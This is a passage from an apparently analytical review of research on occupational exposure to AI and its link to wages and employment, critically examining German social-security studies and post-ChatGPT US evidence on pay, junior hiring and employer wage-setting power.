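| Computing | among the highest | +1.45 |
| Manufacturing | among the highest | −0.80 |
| Law | low | +1.39 |
| Business and administration | low | +1.19 (business and finance), +0.69 (office support) |
| Sales | low | +0.62 |

These gaps are too large to be explained by the different ways the two countries group jobs. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) measures the disagreement by comparing older scores with a new index of exposure to generative AI, which nine raters produced separately. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put jobs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The new index has a rank correlation of 0.80 with Felten and co-authors' general AI score and 0.76 with the human ratings by Eloundou and co-authors, but only 0.31 with Webb's AI score.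 Its correlation is about zero with Webb's software score and −0.47 with the robot score.

Measures of AI exposure differ especially sharply for university teaching. College instructors are among the least exposed occupations on Webb's AI score, but *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) finds that 20 percent of Claude queries match the tasks of postsecondary teachers. That share is high partly because it adds up 37 O\*NET occupations, from teachers of English (1.2 percent of queries) to teachers of computer science (0.3 percent). Some of the queries may also come from students, whose requests to improve an essay resemble a teacher's task.

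Actual AI use also differs from potential use within office work. Adhikari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence & Labor*, compared seven exposure scores with Claude use in 586 occupations. The scores ranked occupations roughly in order of use, but people in computing used Claude more than expected from their scores, and office workers used it less. The most exposed tenth of occupations accounted for about 45 percent of all use.

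High exposure does not guarantee good output either. Sartor and colleagues compared Felten and co-authors' exposure ranking with tests in which experienced workers judged the output of 41 models released between 2023 and 2025. The two mostly agreed, but legal work ranked second on exposure and only tenth on performance. Models could in principle save time on 85 percent of legal tasks, but the judges accepted just under half of the answers, so models completed about 42 percent of legal tasks acceptably. Newer models probably do better.

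Many researchers now ask a language model to score tasks, and the results can depend on which model they use. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models identical tasks and the standard rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the models, and agreement fell as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini placed them much lower. In a difference-in-differences analysis, the size of the estimated economic effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the model, and one set of county-level estimates changed from negative and significant to positive and insignificant.

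One safeguard is to use several exposure scores at once. *AI and Jobs* (2025), by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, found consistent results for employment across five measures. Ranks are also safer to use than levels. Sartor and colleagues compared their language model's ratings with a survey of people and found that the model got the order about right but the level wrong.

### Pay, qualifications and tasks in Germany

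Özgül and colleagues converted Webb's American exposure scores to German occupations and linked them to the records of about 3 million workers from 2012 to 2019. The pattern of exposure differs among robots, software and AI.

| | Robots | Software | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wages rise, exposure | falls sharply | rises, then falls | rises |
| As the required skill level rises, exposure | falls | falls | rises |
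| Most exposed kinds of task | manual, whether routine or not | most kinds about equally, except interactive work | analytical and non-routine |

Low-wage jobs are most exposed to robots, as skill-biased technological change predicts, and middle-wage jobs are most exposed to software, as routine-biased change predicts. High-wage jobs are most exposed to AI, which fits neither theory. Webb found the same three patterns in the United States.

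Software exposure peaks at middle wages but falls steadily with the required skill level. Both patterns can hold because wages and skill levels rank workers differently. A helper in a car plant can earn more than a fully trained hairdresser, so some jobs in the lowest skill grade pay middle wages.

Özgül and colleagues sort jobs by their main type of task. Analytical non-routine work includes planning, managing and analysing. Interactive non-routine work includes advising and marketing. Cognitive routine work covers administration, testing and measuring. Manual work can be routine, like operating machines, or non-routine, like repairs and personal services. Analytical non-routine jobs have the highest AI exposure and interactive ones the lowest. Non-routine manual jobs are about as exposed to robots as routine manual ones, which goes against the routine-biased account even for this older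 technology.

Özgül and colleagues compare the records of German workers in the top and bottom quarters of Webb's scale of AI exposure.

| Share of records, percent | Bottom quarter of AI exposure | Top quarter of AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly analytical non-routine tasks | 16 | 34 |
| Mainly interactive non-routine tasks | 17 | 2 |
| Mainly cognitive routine tasks | 30 | 27 |
| Mainly manual routine tasks | 11 | 24 |
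| Mainly manual non-routine tasks | 27 | 13 |
| University degree | 14 | 27 |
| Men | 44 | 77 |

The group most exposed to AI includes many analysts and engineers, but almost a quarter of its workers do routine manual work, more than twice the share in the least exposed group. Özgül and colleagues describe manual work as less exposed to AI, which is true overall but hides the greater exposure of routine manual work. A score based on exposure to language models would drop most of the machine operators from the most exposed group and add lawyers and salespeople. German pay growth in "AI-exposed" jobs may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of chatbots, because many of the people in those jobs work in factories.

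The data also leave out civil servants and the self-employed, and therefore many German teachers and lawyers. Social security records include earnings only up to a ceiling, so Özgül and colleagues had to estimate the wages above it. The finding that AI exposure rises with wages is well founded, but the pattern among the very best paid is less certain.

### British and newer robot scores

*Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand* (Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka, 2024) offers a partial check, because it also uses patents but not Webb's word pairs or American job descriptions. It compares about 1.3 million patents from 1980 to 2020 with the official descriptions of British occupations. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and these lists were used to measure how similar every patent was to every occupation. An occupation's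 exposure is the number of its matches that fall among the closest 15 percent.

AI exposure again rises with wages across the whole scale, and university graduates are the most exposed. Robot exposure falls with education, as it does with required skill in Germany, but it is highest at middle wages, whereas Webb finds it highest at the bottom. Lábaj and colleagues suggest that robots may not be cost-effective in low-wage jobs with unpredictable settings, such as cleaning. Their keywords may also explain the difference. The printed list of robot keywords includes "system", "computer" and "sensor". If the search used those words on their own, it would have picked up many software patents, and software exposure also peaks at middle wages on Webb's scores.

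The robot score that Sartor and colleagues published in October 2026 supports Webb on this point. They listed 16 abilities that robot makers are working towards, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, and linked them to O\*NET abilities. Average exposure falls from 0.23 standard deviations above the mean in the lowest-paid group of occupations to 0.65 below it in the highest-paid. There are exceptions, such as airline pilots, who are the fourteenth most exposed of 774 occupations. Ranking 22 families of jobs by robot exposure gives almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by language-model exposure, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

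### Why exposed jobs pay more

Jobs exposed to language models paid more even before ChatGPT, mostly because their workers are more educated. Exposure scores are high for jobs that involve a lot of reading, writing and analysis, and employers mostly hire graduates for these jobs.

Workers in exposed jobs can earn more on average because more of them are highly educated, even if exposure has no effect on anyone's pay. Anthropic found that 17.4 percent of the most exposed US workers had graduate degrees just before ChatGPT's release, against 4.5 percent of workers with no exposure. To see the effect on average pay, suppose graduates earn 40 dollars an hour and everyone else earns 25, whatever their exposure. If graduates make up three quarters of the workers in exposed jobs and one quarter elsewhere, average pay is 36.25 dollars in exposed jobs and 28.75 in the others, so exposed workers earn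 26 percent more.

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that women in the US work in more exposed jobs than men on average, but the difference almost disappears among highly educated workers. By contrast, the gap in exposure between education levels is large among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian workers alike. They conclude that education is a fundamental determinant of exposure. Education level doesn't fully explain why exposed workers earn more, however, since they do so even when compared with others at the same broad level. Degrees in engineering and social work, for example, count as the same level but lead to different jobs at different pay.

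Education explains less of the German gap. Workers in the top quarter of Webb's AI scale earned about 60 percent (47 log points) more per day than those in the bottom quarter. Graduates made up 27 percent of the top quarter and 14 percent of the bottom. If graduates earned 60 log points more than others, that difference would account for only about 8 of the 47 log points. The top quarter also has far more men and works in larger firms, and both usually go with higher pay.

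Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that among the American scores, those of Felten et al. and Eloundou et al. largely measure how much mental work a job involves, while Webb's does not. If so, a high score partly reflects the job's need for an educated worker, and it would almost inevitably correlate with pay. Controlling for education only partly solves this. Everyone in an occupation has the same score, so other causes of the pay gap between lawyers and cooks can still look like effects of exposure.

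Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns also try to separate uses of AI that replace work from uses that support it. They count a Claude conversation as automating if the user hands over the task, and as assisting if the user works through it with Claude, asks for a check or wants to learn something. In their regression on US pay data for 2024, total exposure has a small positive link with hourly pay. When they enter the two kinds of use separately, 1 percent more assisting use goes with 2.5 percent higher pay, and 1 percent more automating use goes with 2.3 percent lower pay.

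The coefficients have plausible signs but are implausibly large. They imply that an occupation with 10 percent more assisting use would pay 27 percent more, yet use of Claude varies many times over between occupations. Assisting and automating use also rise and fall together across occupations, and a regression on two such similar variables often gives large coefficients that nearly cancel. The pattern doesn't show that assistance raises pay. The ten occupations where assisting use most exceeds automating use pay 55 dollars an hour on average, compared with 33 dollars for the ten at the other end, but the first group includes software developers, who were well paid before Claude existed.

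## Worker records from before ChatGPT: pay growth in Germany

German social security records follow the same people from year to year, so researchers can check whether pay grew faster in occupations more exposed to AI, and whether the pay advantage of skilled workers grew by a different amount there. The two main studies end in 2019 and 2017. They cover the machine-learning period, when AI mostly classified images, translated text and made predictions from data, so they don't show how chatbots have affected pay.

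### Pay growth and exposure from 2012 to 2019

Özgül and colleagues took about 3.4 million full-time workers, gave each one the score on Webb's AI scale of the occupation he or she held in 2012, and measured how much that person's daily pay had grown by 2019, after inflation. They started in 2012 because Germany had just changed its classification of occupations and because AI patenting took off around then. They stopped in 2019 to keep the pandemic out of the data. Their basic regression is

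ln(pay in 2019) − ln(pay in 2012) = α + β × exposure + controls

with exposure in standard deviations. They estimate β at 0.023, so one standard deviation more exposure went with 2.3 log points more pay growth over the seven years. Someone who earned 100 euros a day in 2012 would be earning about 2.30 euros a day more by 2019 than a similar person in an occupation with average exposure.

Who counts as a similar person depends on the controls. The simplest version compares people who had the same pay in 2012. Özgül and colleagues then add education, sex, age and firm size, followed by exposure to robots and software and an estimate of how generously each firm pays all its staff. Next they add region, industry and a marker for sales and administrative jobs. The fullest version replaces that marker with the broad occupational group, so it compares computing jobs with other computing jobs and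 construction jobs with other construction jobs. The estimate starts at 2.3, drops to 1.1 at the second step and returns to 2.3 in the fullest version.

They also ran the regression with Webb's other two scores, without the occupational groups. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 4.3 points less pay growth for robots and 1.9 points less for software.

### Testing the premium for high skills

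The 2.3 figure is an average over all workers. If AI complemented skill, as computers seem to have done, pay should rise most steeply with exposure in the most skilled jobs. Özgül and colleagues tested this with an interaction term for each grade of required skill above unskilled. Their fullest model gives these results in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Required skill level | Extra growth over unskilled jobs, at average exposure | Interaction with exposure | 95 percent range for the interaction | Pay growth per standard deviation of exposure |
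|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | baseline | baseline | | 1.6 |
| Skilled | 3.0 | −1.4 (0.6) | −2.6 to −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Complex | 6.8 | −0.6 (0.8) | −2.2 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Highly complex | 10.0 | −1.0 (1.1) | −3.2 to 1.2 | 0.6 |

Each figure in the last column is the baseline slope of 1.6 plus the interaction, so for highly complex jobs it is 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6. At average exposure, pay grew 10.0 points more in highly complex jobs than in unskilled jobs. The difference was 9.0 points at one standard deviation above average exposure and 11.0 points at one standard deviation below. Özgül and colleagues conclude that the premium for high skills is "(still) unrelated to AI".

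The estimate is compatible with that conclusion, but also with others. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors (a measure of chance error) of an estimate. For highly complex jobs, that range runs from a narrowing of 3.2 points per standard deviation of exposure to a widening of 1.2. Jobs two standard deviations above average exposure could therefore have lost about 6 of the 10 points of advantage without contradicting the result. With a standard error of 1.1, a test of this kind reliably detects (four times out of five) only a difference of about 3 points, so it would probably have missed a moderate narrowing.

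Even with millions of workers, the estimates carry much uncertainty because everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score, so a second software developer adds little information. Precision depends mainly on the number of occupations, and there are few within one skill grade and occupational group. Özgül and colleagues calculate their standard errors on that basis.

The significance stars in the tables are unreliable. According to the notes, one star means that chance alone would produce an estimate this large less than 5 percent of the time. But the baseline slope of 1.6 has a star even though its standard error is 0.9, which implies about 8 percent. The stars seem to follow the looser thresholds of 10, 5 and 1 percent. Based on the coefficients and standard errors, only the interaction for skilled jobs is clearly different from zero.

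This exception affects many people, because about two thirds of the workers in the records had completed an apprenticeship. The advantage of skilled over unskilled jobs falls from 3.0 points at average exposure to 1.6 points at one standard deviation above average.

The change with AI exposure reverses sign when highly complex jobs are compared with skilled ones, which is closer to what most people mean by a premium for a degree. The advantage of highly complex jobs is then 7.0 points at average exposure and 7.4 points one standard deviation higher. Özgül and colleagues report no standard error for this difference, so the 0.4-point increase deserves little weight, but it does not suggest that AI was eroding the advantage of graduates' jobs over vocational ones.

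The size of the interaction also depends on the controls.

| Controls, each row adding to the one above | Slope for unskilled jobs | Interaction for highly complex jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in 2012 | 4.7 | −4.9 (3.3) |
| Worker and firm characteristics, type of task | 3.0 | −3.2 (2.1) |
| Firm's general pay level, robot and software exposure | 4.8 | −3.7 (2.0) |
| Region, industry, marker for sales and administration | 3.4 | −2.4 (1.4) |
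| Occupational group (replaces the marker) | 1.6 | −1.0 (1.1) |

All five estimates are negative, as are all those for skilled and complex jobs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because every interaction uses the same baseline. If unskilled workers in exposed jobs did well for some other reason, all the interactions would be negative.

The last row, from the fullest model, is not clearly the best one. That model compares people only within occupational groups, which removes many irrelevant differences, such as a building boom that lifts pay throughout construction. But it also removes any effect that AI had on a whole group, such as slower pay growth across computing if AI caused it. The model one step simpler has a range of −5.1 to +0.3, and its central estimate implies that highly complex jobs lose almost a quarter of their advantage for each standard deviation of exposure.

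In the fullest model, the negative interaction between exposure and highly complex jobs comes mostly from women, at −1.4 (1.4) compared with −0.1 (0.9) among men. Each standard deviation of exposure was associated with 2.3 points more pay growth for unskilled women and 0.4 points more for unskilled men.

Özgül and colleagues repeated the test using workers' own education instead of the job's grade. The interaction for the most educated group is −0.3, with a standard error of 0.6. This is a more precise null result, with a range of −1.5 to +0.9. By education, the advantage of the most educated over the middle group shrinks by 1.0 point per standard deviation, whereas by job grade, the advantage of highly complex over skilled jobs grows by 0.4. Both changes are small, and their direction depends on how skill is measured, which is a reason not to rely on either.

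### Analytical and routine work

The results by task type are less consistent with the idea that AI exposure did not affect the rewards for skill. These regressions use jobs with mainly routine cognitive tasks, such as administration and testing, as the baseline.

| Main type of task | Extra growth over cognitive routine jobs, at average exposure | Interaction with exposure | Pay growth per standard deviation of exposure |
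|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive routine | baseline | baseline | 2.7 |
| Analytical non-routine | 1.1 | −1.2 (0.4) | 1.5 |
| Interactive non-routine | 0.7 | −1.3 (0.4) | 1.4 |
| Manual routine | −0.7 | −0.6 (0.2) | 2.1 |
| Manual non-routine | −1.1 | −0.7 (0.4) | 2.0 |

At average exposure, pay in analytical jobs grew 1.1 points more than in cognitive routine ones. At exposure one standard deviation above average, that advantage disappeared (1.1 − 1.2 = −0.1). The interaction between exposure and analytical jobs is negative with every set of controls and similar for men (−1.3) and women (−1.0). It also became more negative over time, from −0.4 after one year to −1.2 after seven, which is consistent with a gradual effect of technology. This is the opposite of what routine-biased theory predicts, which is that analytical workers gain most from machines that take over routine steps.

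*AI, task changes in jobs* (2024) offers a possible explanation. It compares patent-based exposure to AI with surveys of what people do at work, and finds that AI reduced abstract tasks such as gathering information but increased demand for "high-level" routine tasks such as monitoring processes. If the same happened in these occupations, people who check and administer would have gained relative to people who analyse.

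The slopes by task type run from 1.4 to 2.7, while the slopes by skill grade run from 0.2 to 1.6. This difference is puzzling because both models control for skill grade and task type. It may come from how the task measures enter the regression, but it is unclear from the paper whether they enter as categories or as a continuous scale. The differences between task types are safer to use than the slopes themselves.

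### A second German study with a different score

Engberg, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Tasks, Skills and Wages*, use a smaller sample of German records from 2010 to 2017 and a different measure of AI exposure. Their index builds on the ability ratings of Felten and co-authors and adds how fast AI improved each year in nine applications, including image recognition, translation and strategy games. An occupation's score can therefore rise from one year to the next, unlike Webb's fixed scores. The index also gives lower scores to jobs that need a lot of social skill. For robots, they use Webb's score.

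The two studies agree on average pay growth. Engberg and colleagues find that between 2010 and 2017, pay grew by 3.5 log points more for each unit of AI exposure (standard error 0.9) and by 1.6 log points less for each unit of robot exposure (standard error 0.6). Both signs hold when they compare people in the same plant and the same narrow occupational group. Özgül and colleagues use different units, so only the signs are comparable. The agreement is some evidence for these results, because the two exposure scores, one based on patents and the other on abilities, rank factory and office jobs very differently.

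The evidence for the robot penalty is weaker than that for the AI premium. Among workers who stayed in the same occupation, the yearly penalty for robot exposure shrinks by about two thirds and is no longer distinguishable from zero, while the AI premium hardly changes.

American results from the same years are mixed. Engberg and colleagues cite Fossen, Samaan and Sorgner, who used Webb's scores for 2016 to 2021 and also found that pay grew faster with AI exposure and slower with robot and software exposure. They also cite work by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors on job advertisements from 2010 to 2018, which found no effect of AI exposure on occupational wages.

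Engberg and colleagues then test whether a worker's pay rose more in years when AI exposure in the worker's occupation rose more. They compare each worker's own pay over time, so fixed differences in talent don't affect the result. On average, each additional unit of exposure went with 0.9 log points more pay, but this varied widely across the main occupational groups.

| Occupational group | Change in pay per unit of AI exposure, log points (standard error) |
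|---|---|
| Managers | −0.6 (4.0) |
| Professionals | −3.0 (0.7) |
| Technicians | 1.8 (0.5) |
| Clerical support workers | 5.3 (0.6) |
| Service and sales workers | 10.5 (0.8) |
| Craft and trade workers | 0.2 (0.3) |
| Machine operators | −4.3 (0.8) |
| Elementary occupations | 0.8 (1.2) |

As AI exposure rose, pay growth fell for professionals, most of whom have degrees, and rose for clerical, service and sales workers, most of whom don't. The skill premium therefore narrowed with exposure, whereas Özgül and colleagues found no clear change. The changes didn't simply follow skill level, though, since pay growth fell more for machine operators than for professionals.

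Surveys of about 20,000 German workers in each of 2006, 2012 and 2018 suggest an explanation. Workers in knowledge-intensive services, such as accountants, architects and software developers, reported doing many tasks less often in 2018 than in 2006. Non-professional workers also dropped some tasks but took on others, including organising work. Engberg and colleagues think AI took over part of the professionals' work and helped non-professional workers move into more demanding tasks.

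The figures in the table are less certain than they look. When Engberg and colleagues accounted for workers in the same occupation sharing the same AI exposure in their regressions on pay growth, the standard error for AI roughly doubled. They report no such correction for the results by occupational group. If those errors also doubled, the loss among professionals would be only borderline statistically significant, but the gains among clerical and sales workers would still be clear.

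The other problem is that exposure on this index accumulates, so it rises fastest in largely the same occupations every year. Any other gradual change in those occupations, such as the spread of ordinary office software, would look like an effect of AI. Controlling for occupation does not solve this, because it removes only differences that stay constant over time.

The journal version, *Artificial intelligence, tasks, skills and wages* (Engberg, Koch and colleagues, 2025), also reports a positive link on average, with differences between occupational groups. Kjeldsen's Danish summary from Aarhus University, *AI og effekten på jobs, kompetencekrav og løn*, reports that in this version pay still falls with exposure for knowledge-intensive workers and rises for the less educated. Pay also fell for people whose tasks changed a lot while they stayed in the same job. The paper by Özgül and colleagues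 has no journal version so far. The Institute for Employment Research, which supplied their data and employs two of them, lists only the preprint of April 2024.

### Did AI cause the faster growth?

Özgül and colleagues interpret faster pay growth in exposed jobs as a sign that AI made workers more productive, but the timing doesn't fit this very well. The extra growth per standard deviation of exposure was already 1.0 point by 2013, reached 2.1 points by 2017 and then rose by only 0.1 points a year. Nearly half of the seven-year gain came in the first year, when few firms used AI, and the extra growth rose more slowly as the technology improved.

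A purely statistical effect could produce this pattern. Part of anyone's pay in a given year is temporary, such as a bonus or extra overtime. Suppose two people each earned 120 euros a day in 2012, one in an occupation that pays 100 on average and the other in one that pays 140. The first probably had a good year and the second a bad one. If half the gap between each person's pay and their occupation's average is temporary, they will earn about 110 and 130 the next year, even if neither occupation's pay changes. A regression that compares people with equal pay in 2012 would show this as faster growth in the better-paid occupation. Exposed occupations pay more, so their pay would appear to grow faster, especially in the first years. The other controls reduce this problem but probably don't remove it.

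The same effect inflates the 10.0-point advantage of highly complex jobs, 4.8 points of which had appeared by 2013. The 10.0-point figure compares people who earned the same in 2012, and a specialist who earned no more than a helper that year was probably at the start of their career. The pay gap between the average specialist and the average helper must therefore have grown by less than 10.0 points.

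AI was also rare in German workplaces. Engberg and colleagues cite one survey in which 6 to 10 percent of German firms used it around 2020, and another in which up to 45 percent of workers dealt with AI-based systems in 2019. If one standard deviation more exposure raised the share of workers using AI by 10 percentage points, each user's pay would have to grow by an extra 23 points to produce the average of 2.3. If the share rose by 45 percentage points, each user's pay would still have to grow by about 5 points more. Büchel and Monsef (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report that German employees who work with AI earn about 4 percent more per hour than those who don't, and that the link is positive at every level of education. Firms that don't use AI may have had to match the pay of those that do, which would spread the gains. Even so, use of AI can hardly account for most of the 2.3.

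Özgül and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, since AI was only beginning to spread. That would be right if the estimates measured an effect of AI, but other causes may explain most of them. Because AI was still rare, the test for the skill premium had little to detect. We would expect a zero interaction in 2019 whether AI had no bearing on the premium or was about to have a large effect on it.

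In *AI in Demand*, Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025) measure how often local employers asked for AI skills in job advertisements, rather than relying on potential exposure. They link this to German worker records from 2017 to 2023 and find no meaningful displacement of workers on average.

### Weak points in the records

Converting Webb's American scores to German occupations can introduce errors. A German technician who trained in an apprenticeship may do different work from an American with the same job title. Such errors usually push estimates towards zero, which makes a null result more likely.

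The records also leave out pay above the social security ceiling, which is a more serious problem because it affects the best-paid workers. Researchers predict this pay from characteristics such as education and region. In the sample that Engberg and colleagues used, 11.6 percent of pay records were at the ceiling, and the share must be higher in highly complex jobs. Özgül and colleagues don't list AI exposure among the characteristics they used for their predictions. If they didn't use it, predicted pay would reflect exposure only weakly and could hide either a gain or a loss among highly skilled workers in exposed jobs.

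Wage-setting in Germany also makes changes in demand harder to see. Many workers' pay follows industry-wide agreements between unions and employers, and Özgül and colleagues acknowledge that pay may track productivity less closely where such institutions are strong. The national minimum wage, which Germany introduced in 2015, raised pay in the lowest-paid jobs. Many of these, such as cleaning, have little exposure to AI, so the reform may have weakened the measured link between exposure and pay growth among unskilled workers. That would make the interactions for the higher grades look less negative than they should.

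If pay adjusts slowly, effects may appear first in employment. Özgül and colleagues found that workers in more exposed occupations were slightly more likely to move into marginal jobs (those with very low earnings) or out of work, but in the fullest model the difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point per standard deviation of exposure. People who were out of work in 2019 had no pay to compare, yet this regression has the same number of observations as the one for pay growth, so it is unclear how many people who lost their jobs it includes.

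The results exclude anyone who entered the labour market after 2012, because the method requires each person's pay in that year. The estimates therefore don't reflect any fall in starting salaries or difficulty finding work among later graduates.

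## Pay in exposed occupations since November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and most research on AI and wages since then treats that date as a dividing line. Researchers compare how pay changed afterwards in occupations where language models can do much of the work and in occupations where they can do little. These estimates are relative, so if pay in exposed jobs falls by 5 percent compared with pay elsewhere, workers in those jobs may have taken a pay cut or just had smaller raises than other people.

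### Relative pay in American office industries

Azar and colleagues studied six groups of US industries with a lot of desk work: information, finance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative services. They scored every occupation's exposure from 0 to 1, using the measure by Eloundou and co-authors, and tracked pay in two datasets.

The first is official. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about pay, and Azar and colleagues used it to track median hourly wages, after inflation, in 3,092 combinations of occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025. Their regression is

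log wage = a (occupation in industry) + b (industry in year) + β (year) × exposure + θ (year) × remote work

The term a removes lasting differences, such as accountants in banks always earning more than receptionists in banks. The term b removes anything that affects a whole industry in a given year. β measures how pay in more exposed occupations moved compared with less exposed ones in the same industry, relative to 2022. The last term does the same for the share of an occupation's job advertisements that offered remote work before ChatGPT. The paper also reweights the data to make occupations with high and low exposure more alike in broad type, industry and suitability for remote work.

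The second set comes from Revelio Labs, a company that collects online professional profiles. It runs to June 2026 and lets Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same firm and year. Its posted wages are the figures in job advertisements. Its starting wages cover far more jobs, but Revelio estimates them from advertisements, pay websites, visa applications and a household survey, taking account of the firm, job title, place and rank.

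In the official data, pay at the 90th percentile of AI exposure had fallen by 4.9 percent relative to pay at the 10th by 2025. By 2026, the relative fall was 8.7 percent for posted wages and 10.8 percent for starting wages. Azar and colleagues expect new hires' pay to react sooner than the official figures, which also cover people hired years ago.

The estimates for 2018 to 2021 are all close to zero, so pay in exposed and other occupations moved in parallel before ChatGPT. The later fall appears under most changes of method, but its size varies. In the official data, it averages 4.6 percent over 2023 to 2025. Without the reweighting, it is about 1.3 percent over the same range of exposure, and with a different reweighting formula, it is about 6.8 percent. In the Revelio data, giving every group of workers equal weight cuts the average effect by more than half. The fall is largest in information,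 smaller in finance and professional services, and absent in administrative services. It is more than twice as large in firms with over 250 employees as in firms with under 50.

Azar and colleagues found no statistically detectable change in employment and conclude that AI has so far affected pay before jobs. The official data don't support much confidence that jobs are still unaffected. The central estimate is a fall in employment of about 11 percent across the same range of exposure, and the 95 percent range runs from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of about a tenth.

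### Junior and senior posts

Revelio sorts posts by their place in the firm's hierarchy, so Azar and colleagues could repeat the analysis by rank. The table shows their yearly coefficients as the percentage fall in pay from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure.

| Year | Official median wage | Starting wage, all ranks | Junior | Mid-level | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.2 (not significant) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
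| 2024 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2025 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| 2026 | no data yet | 10.8 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 (not significant) |

By 2026 pay had fallen most for junior posts. IESE's explanation is that firms give juniors much of the drafting, summarising, coding and basic analysis that language models do well. Age matters less than rank. Junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties, but the fall for mid-level posts came mainly from people under 40.

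In 2023, however, the fall was about the same at every rank. That doesn't look much like the effect of AI taking over beginners' tasks, and few firms had reorganised work around chatbots by then. The pattern IESE describes appears clearly only from 2025. The evidence for it is also weaker than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Over the whole period since 2022, the junior and senior estimates differ by about 1.3 standard errors, if the two are independent. For 2026 alone, they differ by about 2.

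The fall shown in the table is larger for all ranks together than for any single rank. Weighted by their shares of new posts, the 2026 estimates for the three ranks average about 5 percent, roughly half the overall 10.8 percent. Part of the difference may come from the samples, since not every firm hires at every rank each year. The rest would have to come from new posts in exposed jobs shifting towards lower-paid ranks. But controlling for the education and experience of new hires hardly changes the overall estimate, and other research finds that firms have been hiring fewer beginners. Until someone resolves this puzzle, the estimates by rank are the safer guide to how pay changed for a given kind of post.

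When skill is measured by rank, the skill premium rose in occupations with high AI exposure. By 2026, the gap between senior and junior starting pay had grown by about 6 log points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th. This agrees with Levy Yeyati and colleagues' finding that the return to the first years of experience rose in exposed occupations.

The link is much weaker if skill means education. Azar and colleagues suggest that falling pay in knowledge-intensive occupations may be the start of a reversal of skill-biased technological change. But in the industries they study, the most exposed group after computing is office and administrative support, where many workers have no degree. Lower pay for clerks would widen the college wage premium and lower pay for programmers would narrow it, so an average across both doesn't show which way the premium moved. Azar and colleagues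 examine the national college premium in a separate paper.

### Fewer job moves and the power of employers

Pay can fall without layoffs if workers have no better job to move to. Azar and colleagues found that the share of workers leaving their employer each year fell by 3.0 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, or about 19 percent of its level before ChatGPT. Almost all of the fall came from fewer people moving straight to another job, while moves into longer spells without work hardly changed. Unlike pay, job moves fell at every rank and in every age group.

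Changing employer is one of the main ways people get a raise, and the threat of leaving makes employers pay more to keep them. To see whether that threat had weakened, Azar and colleagues estimated how strongly departures respond to pay. A firm that is losing staff may raise wages in response, which would distort a direct comparison of wages and departures. They therefore predicted each occupation's wage from how generously the same firm pays people in other occupations, and used only the predicted part in their estimate.

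Workers at all levels of AI exposure became less sensitive to pay after ChatGPT's release, and the change was largest among the most exposed. In the most exposed fifth of workers, 1 percent higher pay reduced departures by about 5.2 percent before the release and by 2.9 percent afterwards. In the least exposed fifth, the reduction shrank from 1.9 to 1.4 percent.

A standard formula turns these figures into a wage markdown, the gap between what a worker adds to revenue and what the worker is paid, as a share of pay:

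markdown = 1 / (2 × response of departures to pay)

The markdown rises 75 percent for the most exposed fifth, from 0.097 to 0.170, and 38 percent for the least exposed, from 0.267 to 0.369. Azar and colleagues conclude that employers now have more room to set wages without losing staff, especially in exposed occupations.

The percentage changes in the markdown overstate the effect on exposed workers' pay, because their markdown started so low. For a worker in the most exposed fifth who adds 100 dollars to revenue, the formula gives pay of about 91 dollars before ChatGPT and 85 dollars after, a fall of 6 percent. In the least exposed fifth, pay goes from 79 to 73 dollars, a fall of 7 percent, and in the three fifths between them it falls by 9 to 10 percent. By this calculation, employers' growing power cut pay everywhere, and by no more in the most exposed jobs, so it can't explain why pay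 fell there relative to other jobs. Azar and colleagues describe the markdowns as illustrative and accept that weaker demand for exposed tasks could produce the same drop in job moves. The calculation favours weaker demand as the main cause of the relative fall in pay.

### Payroll records: fewer beginners, little change in pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). There was no such gap among experienced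 workers.

Employers cut hiring rather than dismissing more people. The drop in employment is also limited to certain uses of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish between using Claude to automate work and using it to assist workers. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment is about 10 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use, but has no clear relationship with assisting use. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment is about 2.4 percent higher for each additional standard deviation of assisting use.

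Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that trends in base salary hardly differ by exposure or age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young new hires was not clearly related to exposure, and for older new hires it rose a little faster in exposed jobs. They offer two explanations. AI may remove simple tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others, with opposite effects on pay, or employers may be slow to change salaries, so that weaker demand appears in hiring first.

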